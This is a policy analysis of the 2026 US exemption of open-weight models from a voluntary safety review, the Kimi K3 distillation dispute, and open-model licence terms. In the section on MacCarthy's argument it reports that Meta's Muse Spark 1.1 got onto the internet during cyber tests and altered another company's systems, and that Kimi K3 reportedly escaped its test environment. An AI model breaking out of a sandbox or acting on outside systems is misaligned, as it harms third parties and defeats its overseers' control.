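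Government requests work less well for getting a lab to release its weights than for getting it to withhold them. The Commerce Department can threaten to restrict a model that a company wants to sell, but it can't use export law to force a company to release weights. Officials can offer more sympathetic consideration on another issue, or point out that open American models are exempt from the voluntary testing. Neither is likely to be worth the lost fees to a lab with a very profitable closed model.

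A request to withhold weights would leave less room for compromise than the one OpenAI accepted. OpenAI could admit 20 partners, add more the following week and open the model to everyone after the tests, because the weights stayed on computers it controlled. A lab that gave 20 partners the weights of a future open model for a trial would have to trust all of them not to leak the files. A single leak would make the weights public, whatever the lab had agreed with the White House.

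## Why did Washington exempt American open models from its 2026 safety review?

The White House has published neither the framework containing the exemption nor its reasons for granting it. Two documents from the dispute are public: the executive order that set up the review, and a letter that more than 200 companies and organisations signed while officials were still settling the details. Most other information comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. They agree that officials want to test the best closed models and leave open ones alone, but they say little about why.

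### The executive order of 2 June

Much of President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about protecting computers from attack. For example, the order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches.

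Section 3, which covers new models, gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are in cyber operations and set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would decide which models had crossed it. By the same date, the departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model in progress was covered, let the government examine it, and help choose "trusted partners" who would get early access, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

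The order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. News reports often describe this as a 30-day review before release, but the public might have to wait longer. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and that some industry officials wanted 14. Trump also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the three lead departments must consult. Ten days later Commerce, which is not one of those three, restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos.

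The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. It does not mention open weights. Coverage depends on a model's cyber capabilities, so the order's wording could have covered an open model that was good enough at hacking. Officials must therefore have added the exemption in the two months after the order.

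An early but ambiguous hint of officials' thinking came on 14 July, when National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told reporters that the order "also includes open-source scanning and deconfliction" and that the president's vision depended on "securing and bolstering our open-source ecosystem". Semafor took this as a sign that the administration wanted to support American makers of open models (*White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models*, 2026). But the order uses terms similar to "scanning" and "deconfliction" to describe its clearinghouse, which looks for software flaws, so Cairncross may have meant open-source programs such as Linux. Semafor also reported that Reflection AI and similar firms had pitched the White House their own framework for open models, and that an unnamed senior official had left open the possibility of further executive action because of concerns about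 China.

### Kimi K3 and the accusation of distillation

Two days after Cairncross spoke, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. According to a Reuters story in The Standard, *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot called it the world's largest open-weight system, with performance approaching Fable's.

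The White House responded before Moonshot released the weights. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) quotes an X post by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, saying that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" to distil American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table." Stan (2026), in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, reports that a White House official also said Moonshot had used Nvidia chips it was not allowed to have.

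The chip accusation fits more easily into export law. Exporting American goods to a foreign organisation on the Entity List requires a licence, which officials usually refuse. *Nvidia Shares Are Priced For Everything To Go Wrong*, an article in The Information, cites a spokesperson for Commerce's export bureau who confirmed a formal investigation into whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms were gaining access to advanced American chips. Listing Moonshot could cut it off from such chips, but would do less to stop people downloading its weights, because the list only restricts what they send to the company.

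Officials also tried to separate the distillation they objected to from the kind American companies practise every day. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration treated small-scale or authorised distillation as a normal part of AI development, but called it theft when a company did it on an industrial scale through fraudulent accounts, evasion or breaches of an American provider's terms. When asked whether distillation was a technical or a policy problem, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was "definitely a technical issue".

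It is hard to say how much of K3's performance came from distillation. In an April cable, the State Department had warned that distilled models can look comparable on selected benchmarks but "do not replicate the full performance of the original system". If that applied to K3, the model was less of a threat than its scores suggested, but if K3 really was almost as good as Fable, Moonshot must have done much more than copy. Uren notes that both Dean Ball, at OpenAI, and Nathan Lambert doubted that distillation could explain the result. Ball's doubt is somewhat more credible because his employer would have benefited from the opposite conclusion. Fable is also unlikely to have been the main source, because Anthropic had switched it off for 19 of the 34 days before K3 appeared. A model of K3's size takes a long time to train, so Fable's answers probably affected only the later stages.

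But distillation does seem to help. In November, people familiar with Z.ai's plans told Reuters that its next flagship, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule. One of them attributed the delay partly to American labs' better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This suggests that Z.ai was relying on American models' outputs. The same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. Z.ai may both benefit from distillation and do good research.

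China's Commerce Ministry flatly denied the accusation that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to a summary by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. CTech's *The AI cold war escalates as China and U.S. clash* reports that the ministry also accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and threatened to retaliate.

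By then people were lobbying on both sides. Uren cites a source, whom Axios described as close to the administration, who said that every three to five months leading labs or their allies ask it to ban open-weight models. The claim rests on that one anonymous source, who did not name the labs. The campaign against restrictions was much more visible. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, met Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trump in the last week of July, and hundreds of companies signed a letter.

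### The letter of 24 July

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) appeared within about a day of the accusations against Moonshot. The signatories compare the choice the United States faces with AI to the one it faced with the open-source software movement of the 1980s, whose work now supports most of the internet. They argue that American leadership depends on how widely the country uses AI rather than on any one frontier model. With open weights, they say, a business can keep "frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and run cheaper, specialised models for everything else. They add that open weights make model developers, cloud providers and application companies compete, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier.

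The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue against prohibition because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and outsiders can examine an open model for weaknesses. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure for a country.

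The signatories largely agree with the White House on distillation. Both defend the technique but not unlawful extraction from closed models, which the signatories want to address through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". They disagree mainly about how broad the penalties should be. Officials were considering measures against whole companies, and the signatories feared that those measures would also limit open models or distillation in general.

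The letter does not mention China or Kimi K3, although they were the reason for the dispute. The signatories' economic arguments also support access to Chinese models, since a start-up that saves money by running an open model saves just as much if the model is Chinese. They may have found that access easier to defend without naming Chinese models. The signatories opposed "premature restrictions" and said that openness allows for "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation". They did not ask for an exemption from pre-release testing, so if officials exempted open models because of the letter, they gave the industry more than it had publicly requested.

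The published list of signatories includes OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon, but signing did not oblige any of them to release a model. Each had something to gain. Restrictions on popular open models would probably have reduced demand for Nvidia's chips and for the cloud services of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Amazon also has a stake in Anthropic, so it can profit whether customers choose open or closed models, and the letter put no pressure on Google to open Gemini. Meta was about to return to open releases and, because it trailed the leading labs, benefited most from the letter's defence of distillation. OpenAI's interest was the least obvious, but it had gpt-oss to defend, and the passage on unlawful extraction protected its main products. Ball's post against open weights a week earlier had also probably annoyed some of the developers OpenAI sells to.

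Many of the other signatories, including Uber, DoorDash and Comcast, mainly use AI and don't sell models, and they wanted lower prices. Reflection AI, Poolside and Mistral make open models, so a restriction might have threatened their whole business.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. The company sells access to closed models, has no open-weight models like gpt-oss or Gemma to protect, and makes the model that officials accused Moonshot of copying. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* reports that Anthropic has pressed for tighter scrutiny of open-weight models and limits on chip sales to China. Its commercial interest and its stated safety concerns were both reasons not to sign, so we can't tell from its absence which mattered more. The Next Web also describes OpenAI as missing from the open-weights side in July, but OpenAI added its name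 after the letter first appeared and is on the published list.

### What officials showed the companies on 4 August

A White House official said that officials finished the framework by the deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On Tuesday 4 August, the White House presented the finished version to staff from selected companies. Nvidia employees took part, and the group discussed open models, according to Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

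People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It excludes open models, and under a further clause, nothing in it should restrict them after release. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day government review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials asked companies to submit models close to their final form.

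Two other news organisations published similar accounts from their own anonymous sources. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, cite three people who said the review would focus on the top products of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, adds that Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not.

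Ramkumar's sources described an exemption for open models made by American companies, whereas the others described one for open models in general. The difference has little practical effect, since a voluntary review was never likely to include Chinese labs. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that companies cooperate because they want to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that." The previous year, officials had considered a separate measure for Chinese models, an executive order that would have let American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

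The exemption may not be permanent. Officials told companies at the meeting that they were considering adding open models later, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Daily Signal, 2026). A likely trigger is a leap in capabilities, after which an exempt model might have to undergo review, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American reports by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. A lab that trains a model for a year because it expects to skip the review can't be sure the exemption will still exist when the model is ready.

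It can't read the exact terms either, unless officials have shown them to it. The order required officials to classify the tests, but not to keep the framework secret. Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document would keep changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but told Mitchell there was "no good reason to hide how the program works." Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or what the thresholds were. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, some feared that companies outside the meeting would not volunteer for a review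 they knew so little about.

A month later, one of Axios's sources still summed up the government's definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what it covered among the things the public did not know.

### Possible reasons for the exemption

The simplest explanation is that open models were not yet good enough to worry about. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that they lacked the advanced capabilities of the best American closed models. But if that were the only reason, the government would not have needed an exemption. A capability threshold would already have left out weaker models, so an explicit exemption makes a difference only for open models that reach the threshold.

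Officials may have wanted to reassure companies about that case. The White House had been asking for leading American open models since July 2025, and K3 had just shown how strong the Chinese alternatives were. Delaying an American open model by a month would have helped Moonshot and Alibaba, whose models faced no review. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution offered Axios another political motive, suggesting that officials feared "a closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition.

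Lobbying probably also played a part. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University, who opposes the exemption, attributes it partly to a successful campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. Huang's meetings took place days before the framework was due, and Nvidia's staff attended the presentation. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had seen a draft before the deadline, and it is not publicly known whether that draft already exempted open models. If it did, Huang may have protected an exemption that officials had already chosen.

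The exemption also has a practical reason, which is that the order releases a model in stages, first to the government, then to trusted partners and then to the public. Officials could test an open model before its release too, but the trusted-partner stage doesn't suit weights that any partner could leak, and once the model was public, the review would have nothing left to control. The clause about models already released may reflect this.

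The exemption gives labs a reason to publish, but probably a small one. The lab in the earlier example would lose $100 million in fees by releasing its weights and gain $80 million in other business. If it expected to earn those fees evenly over four months, before competitors caught up, and a review took one of those months, keeping the model closed would be worth only $75 million. The lab would then do better to publish and skip the review. For the lab with $500 million at stake, the closed model would still be worth $375 million after the delay, far more than $80 million. Any lab that can prepare its launch while officials run their tests would lose less than a month.

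OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would benefit most from avoiding the review, but they also have the most to lose by publishing their best models. Meta had much less to lose, but Ramkumar's sources thought it might not have to submit even its closed models, in which case it would have gained nothing from the exemption. The exemption is therefore a poor explanation for Meta's decision to open Muse Spark 1.2, which Zuckerberg announced six days after the meeting.

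### MacCarthy's case against the exemption

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, agrees with the industry that banning open models would be a terrible idea. But he argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights, because he considers publication a separate business decision.

MacCarthy's best example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During cybersecurity tests, it got onto the internet because an outside testing company, Irregular, had misconfigured the environment, and it then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, weeks after it began selling access to the model. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing 1.1 rigorously but exempting 1.2 because Meta plans to release its weights. He adds that Kimi K3 also escaped from its test environment, according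 to cybersecurity researchers, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

The usual argument against reviewing the safety of open models is that it is pointless, because users can remove the safeguards, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy cites a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, in which a Chinese open model without its guardrails answered a question about how to make poliovirus. But he notes that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models through fine-tuning or distillation, and nobody treats that as a reason to exempt closed models from review.

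MacCarthy's comparison is weaker than he makes it sound. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can inspect what customers are doing, block them and repair the weakness for everyone. The maker of an open model can do none of this after release. But that difference gives MacCarthy a better argument than the one he uses, which is that a dangerous open model needs a review more than an equally dangerous closed one. If nobody can fix an open model later, the weeks before publication are the only time when an outside test can prevent harm. Testers could also measure what the model can do without its safeguards, which is what matters if attackers are going to remove them.

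A review has little effect unless somebody can stop a model that fails, so MacCarthy also wants the government to be able to ban dangerous models, including open ones. Critics say a ban would only keep the weights from law-abiding Americans. He answers that most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He compares the ban to gun control, which makes guns harder to get even though some people evade it.

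He is probably right about the largest models, since few people could run K3 without a data centre. But a smaller model distilled from it might fit on an ordinary computer, where a cloud provider would not see it being used. He admits that foreign hosts are a problem even for large models, and looks to cooperation with China for a solution. He thinks Washington would have more leverage in the talks due to start in September if every model, foreign or domestic, had to meet American safety rules before it could enter the US market. The exemption for American open models gives up that leverage.

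A proposal to keep models off the market goes much further than adding open models to the existing framework, because a voluntary review can't block a release. Congress would probably have to pass a law.

### The Brookings case for open models

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) came out on 10 August, between the White House meeting and MacCarthy's article. It defends open models in general and doesn't discuss the exemption. Its main claim is that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones at home and let other countries lead in open ones.

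Part of the argument is about security, since anyone can examine an open model, but only the developer can look inside a closed one. Closed models' guardrails can also hinder people defending a system. Hugging Face's investigators turned to an open model in July only after Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable had refused much of the work.

Brookings also lists ordinary commercial benefits of open models. They can run on board a rescue drone, which can't wait for a response from a distant data centre. Other companies can build more specialised tools around an open model than the maker of a closed one would build itself. If a handful of closed providers dominate, they may gain enough influence over regulators to keep competitors out.

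None of this is an argument against testing every model. After a month's review, the drone could still run the same model and investigators could still download it. Outside scrutiny is useful, but it begins after publication, when it is too late to withdraw a dangerous model. Someone could therefore accept almost everything in the Brookings commentary and still agree with MacCarthy that the government should test open and closed models alike.

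The best reply Brookings could make is that the same rule can burden an open developer more than a closed one. OpenAI could put engineers in Washington to help officials with their tests, which a start-up with a few dozen employees might find difficult. A closed developer that fails a test can often add a filter to its service and try again, while an open developer may have to retrain the model or keep it private. This is a good argument for a quick review with published standards, and perhaps for exempting small developers, but a weaker one for exempting a company as large as Meta.

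Brookings also opposes a ban on Chinese models and compares it to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices at home while Chinese makers took over other markets. The comparison fits well for countries that would keep using Chinese models whatever Washington did. It fits less well within the United States, because model files are much harder to keep out than cars, so a ban would mostly affect companies that obey the law.

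### From August to December

The exemption did not make open weights a priority across the government. In August the White House science office published a national security technology strategy with 15 critical areas, including AI. Its appendix lists 12 subfields of AI, from robotics to foundation models, but not open-weight AI. Brain-computer interfaces and digital assets do appear elsewhere in the document. The Next Web reports that Patrick Tucker of Nextgov called the omission a huge oversight. But the strategy describes its subfields as illustrative and "not meant to be comprehensive", and "foundation models" could include open ones. The science office must still publish a more detailed plan for AI, which could include open weights.

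Washington was also slow to carry out its threats against Chinese labs, and it had hesitated before. In June, Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had not added anyone to the Entity List since the previous October, its longest pause in more than a decade, even though a government committee had approved new listings. Officials were weighing the risks to trade.

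When Commerce did act in November, it targeted computing power. A rule announced on 16 November placed "significantly more scrutiny" on chip sales to foreign data centres, Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. It covers data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, including China, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Chinese labs had been able to rent Nvidia processors abroad without importing them. Huang, who had lobbied for open models in July, resigned from Nvidia the week before the rule was announced.

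On 24 November, Commerce put seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. One was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, and the others had links to Megaspeed, a data-centre company that bought many Nvidia chips, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips to people not allowed to have them. Commerce did not say that they had done so. Stanciuc's *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (2026) reports that Alibaba denied Apex had ever diverted any chips and said it would contest the listing. Moonshot was not among the seven, and the stated reason did not concern distillation.

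The chip rule may still hurt Chinese open models more than a sanction for distillation would have. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, and that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could slip into 2027. These forecasts come from unnamed sources, and the rule had been in force for only a week at the time. But a chip shortage can at least delay models the labs haven't trained yet. The rule also still lets American companies use Chinese weights that are already public.

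That freedom, like the exemption, depends on decisions the administration could reverse, so both sides have turned to Congress. MacCarthy wants lawmakers to make safety reviews mandatory and to include open models by name. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the present review "voluntary" in name only. It accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily, but wants disclosure and court review whenever the government uses that power, including against open weights. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that companies in every sector benefit from them, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

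## How do national strategies reach the terms of a licence?

The AI Action Plan praises open-weight models without recommending a licence, so companies that release them still choose their own terms. Most of the restrictions they add protect revenue. Government policy has had a clearer effect on clauses that address military use or exclude whole countries. The European Union also offers a modest legal benefit for permissive terms.

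### From Llama's contract to MIT

Meta published its Llama models under a licence it had written itself. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (25 September 2024) covers use, reproduction, distribution and modification. Any company whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needed a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. Companies that passed that threshold later did not need one, so the clause was evidently meant for the few companies that were already about Meta's size. Everyone else who distributed the model or built a product on it had to display "Built with Llama", and developers who used Llama to train a new model had to begin its name with "Llama". A separate policy listed forbidden uses, including military ones.

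OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, which has no user limit and doesn't require a product to display the model's name. Users who pass the model on must keep the legal notices and mark the files they have changed. OpenAI added a usage policy of a few lines, which mostly requires users to obey the law.

DeepSeek has used the MIT licence since R1. The custom licence for its previous model, V3, barred all military use, but MIT has no such clause. Alibaba and Z.ai took longer to reach permissive terms. Huxiu's *开源模型商业化转向* (2026), a Chinese business article on model licences, reports that in 2023 Alibaba required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to apply for permission to use Qwen. Z.ai first limited ChatGLM-6B to non-commercial research, then allowed free commercial use after registration, and moved its flagship models to MIT with GLM-4.5.

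Mistral has mixed permissive and restrictive terms for most of its history. It published Mistral 7B and Mixtral under Apache 2.0 in 2023. In 2024 it released the larger Mistral Large 2 under a research licence, so companies had to buy a separate licence for commercial use. In December 2025 it returned to Apache 2.0 for Mistral Large 3 but withheld free use of its coding model Devstral 2 from companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Mistral's French nationality and its appeal to governments that want sovereign AI stayed the same throughout, so they can't explain these changes. The changes are consistent with a company deciding model by model what it could sell.

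| Model | Licence | Who needs separate permission |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Meta's own | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at release; EU users of the multimodal versions have no licence |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | MIT | Nobody |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | Nobody |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba's own | Hosts and makers of AI work assistants with over $50 million in yearly revenue |
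| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Hosts with over $20 million in yearly revenue |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral's research licence | All commercial users |
| Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | Nobody |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta's own | Companies with over $20 million in monthly revenue that deploy it in products |

### Charging the companies that sell access

The newest restrictions mostly concern hosts that sell access to other companies' models. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 only required large products to display the model's name. For K3, according to the clause Willison quotes, any "Model as a Service" business must also make a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. Moonshot no longer calls the licence a modified MIT licence, and it describes the model as open-weight rather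 than open-source.

The threshold applies to a company's total revenue, however little of it comes from Kimi. In Huxiu's example, a start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from selling access to models needs no agreement, but a cloud company that earns $10 billion may need one as soon as it begins to offer K3. In practice the clause affects few Chinese hosts apart from the cloud businesses of the largest technology companies. SiliconFlow, the biggest independent host in China, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025.

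Moonshot wants a share of what these hosts earn. The head of DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, confirmed a commercial agreement with Moonshot that includes help with deployment and early access to the next model. Huxiu also cites Reuters reports that Moonshot has asked for as much as 30% of revenue, and that it was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in August. The investment firm Wing VC estimated that companies serving open models keep 40 to 45% of their revenue as gross margin. If so, paying Moonshot 30% of revenue would take at least two-thirds of a host's gross margin unless the host raised its prices.

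Alibaba went further with Qwen3.8-Max. It restricts hosts and also makers of "AI Work Assistants", meaning coding and office tools, and gives its own products Qoder and QwenWork as examples. It leaves out translation tools and shopping services, which compete less directly with what it sells. Alibaba dropped the revenue threshold for an experimental model released on 26 August, so even a tiny company that hosts the model or makes such assistants with it needs permission. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B remains under Apache 2.0 and can attract developers without taking much business from Alibaba's main products.

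These clauses also suggest how far political pressure reaches. If Ben Thompson is right that a speech by Xi Jinping influenced Alibaba's promise to publish the weights of its flagship model, the speech affected the decision to release them but didn't stop Alibaba from charging competitors to use them.

DeepSeek and Z.ai found other ways to make money. DeepSeek sells access to its models through its own service. On the day it published new V4-Pro weights under the MIT licence, it announced that the service's peak price for output would rise from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that third parties could not match DeepSeek's costs. The price rise still gave those competitors more room. Z.ai earned almost three-quarters of its 2025 revenue by installing models on customers' systems. A permissive licence helps that business because customers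 can try a model freely before paying Z.ai to set it up.

Software companies had the same problem before AI. Huxiu points out that MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp changed their licences from 2018 onwards because cloud companies were hosting their free products and keeping the income.

### Meta's exception for national security

Meta's policy for Llama prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's armed forces. In a paper that June, they had described fine-tuning an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised and broke its policy, and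 that one outdated American model hardly mattered compared with China's own spending on AI.

Three days later, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that US government agencies working on defence and national security, and their contractors, could use Llama. The companies he named included Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Meta kept its general ban on military use but exempted particular governments. It extended the exemption to the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, as well as NATO and EU institutions.

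The Reuters story probably didn't cause the change. Meta could hardly have recruited more than a dozen contractors in three days, and Clegg described work that some of them were already doing, such as Oracle's use of Llama to help aircraft technicians with maintenance documents. The story may have affected when and how Meta announced the change. Clegg argued that widespread use of American open models served the country's interests, and that argument would have been awkward to keep making while the Chinese military used Llama and the Pentagon had no permission to.

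This is the clearest case of foreign policy affecting a licence. The countries on Meta's list are American allies, and a purely commercial list would probably have included other countries with large defence budgets, such as India or Saudi Arabia. Meta also had something to gain, because contractors that build on Llama become familiar with its tools, and Meta could tell officials it was helping with national defence. It could please the government without giving up any fees or publishing anything that wasn't already public.

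An Apache or MIT licence needs no such exception, but it also permits the Chinese military to use the model.

### The EU's relief for open models

The EU's AI Act is the most direct attempt to reward a particular kind of licence. Article 53 gives providers of general-purpose models four main duties: to keep technical documentation that regulators can request, give information to companies that build on the model, maintain a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

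A provider of a free and open-source model is excused from the documentation duties but must still meet the two duties on copyright and training content. If the provider is based outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use.

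The European Commission interpreted that condition strictly in guidelines published in July 2025. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, forbids redistribution, applies restrictions above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Apache 2.0 and MIT qualify. Llama's licence does not, because of its 700-million-user clause. Mistral's research licence did not qualify either, and Moonshot's terms for K3 appear not to. A company can therefore lose the relief by adding a clause that affects only a few of its largest competitors.

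Even a company with a fully permissive licence loses the relief if its model carries "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk once training has used more than $10^{25}$ operations, although a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate smaller models. Providers of such models must also evaluate and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act makes this distinction because publishing a model can replace some of the paperwork, since people can examine the files themselves, but doesn't make a powerful model less dangerous. According to the Act's preamble, compliance may also be harder to secure after an open release.

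A rough calculation shows which models are near the threshold. Training a language model takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters the model uses at a time and $D$ the number of training tokens. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters at a time and would reach $10^{25}$ operations after about 40 trillion tokens, which is plausible for a model of its class. The larger gpt-oss model uses about 5 billion and would need more than 300 trillion. The calculation leaves out some later stages of training, which also count towards the limit.

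The relief is therefore unlikely to persuade a lab to open its best model. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, then its most capable model. If that model carries systemic risk, Meta has the same duties under Article 53 whether or not it publishes the weights. For a smaller model, the relief might persuade a company to choose Apache 2.0 if it has no strong reason to prefer its own terms. But the relief removes only some documentation, and a company such as Meta has to write similar documents for its larger models anyway.

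European policy on open licences was also partly a response to what a European company was already doing. Mistral was publishing models under Apache 2.0 by September 2023, before negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, and France pressed for lighter rules on such models in the final months of the negotiations.

### Excluded countries

Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to use its multimodal models, which process images as well as text. They could still use the text-only models, as well as finished products that contained a multimodal one. In April 2025 the exclusion covered all of Llama 4, because every model in that family was multimodal.

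Meta had said in July 2024 that it would withhold such models because of Europe's "unpredictable" regulation. Its main dispute at the time was over privacy law, not the AI Act. In June the Irish data protection regulator had asked Meta to stop using Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts for training, and Meta had agreed to pause. That dispute gave Meta a legal reason for caution, but it doesn't fully explain the clause. Meta still allowed Europeans to use the models inside American products, where any legal problem with how the models were trained would remain.

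The exclusion also put pressure on European regulators, which was probably one of Meta's two reasons for it. Less than a week before Llama 3.2 came out, Meta and several dozen other companies and researchers published an open letter warning that Europe would miss out on open and multimodal AI unless its rules became clearer. Withholding a model gave officials an example of what they might lose.

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, has since excluded even more countries. Its licence for the video model H3 gives no rights to users in the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, though organisations there can apply for permission if they promise to take suitable compliance measures. According to Huxiu, MiniMax's head of developer relations attributed the American exclusion to a copyright lawsuit by Hollywood studios, while the company attributed the others to regulations that were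 still changing. By MiniMax's account, the American exclusion was a response to a private lawsuit rather than to the rivalry between Washington and Beijing.

### Did American companies follow Chinese ones?

American companies adopted more permissive terms after Chinese labs did. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025, Alibaba adopted Apache 2.0 for the Qwen3 family in April, and OpenAI used the same licence for gpt-oss in August. Google had released earlier Gemma models under custom terms that listed prohibited uses and reserved its right to restrict use, but switched to Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4 in April 2026. Meta followed with Muse Glimmer that August; *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (Meta, 2026) lists the licence as Apache 2.0.

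Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed the licence as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". Saini (2026), in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, reports that Amanda Brock, who runs the British open-technology group OpenUK, called it a true open-source licence without commercial restrictions but said the model itself still fell short of full open source.

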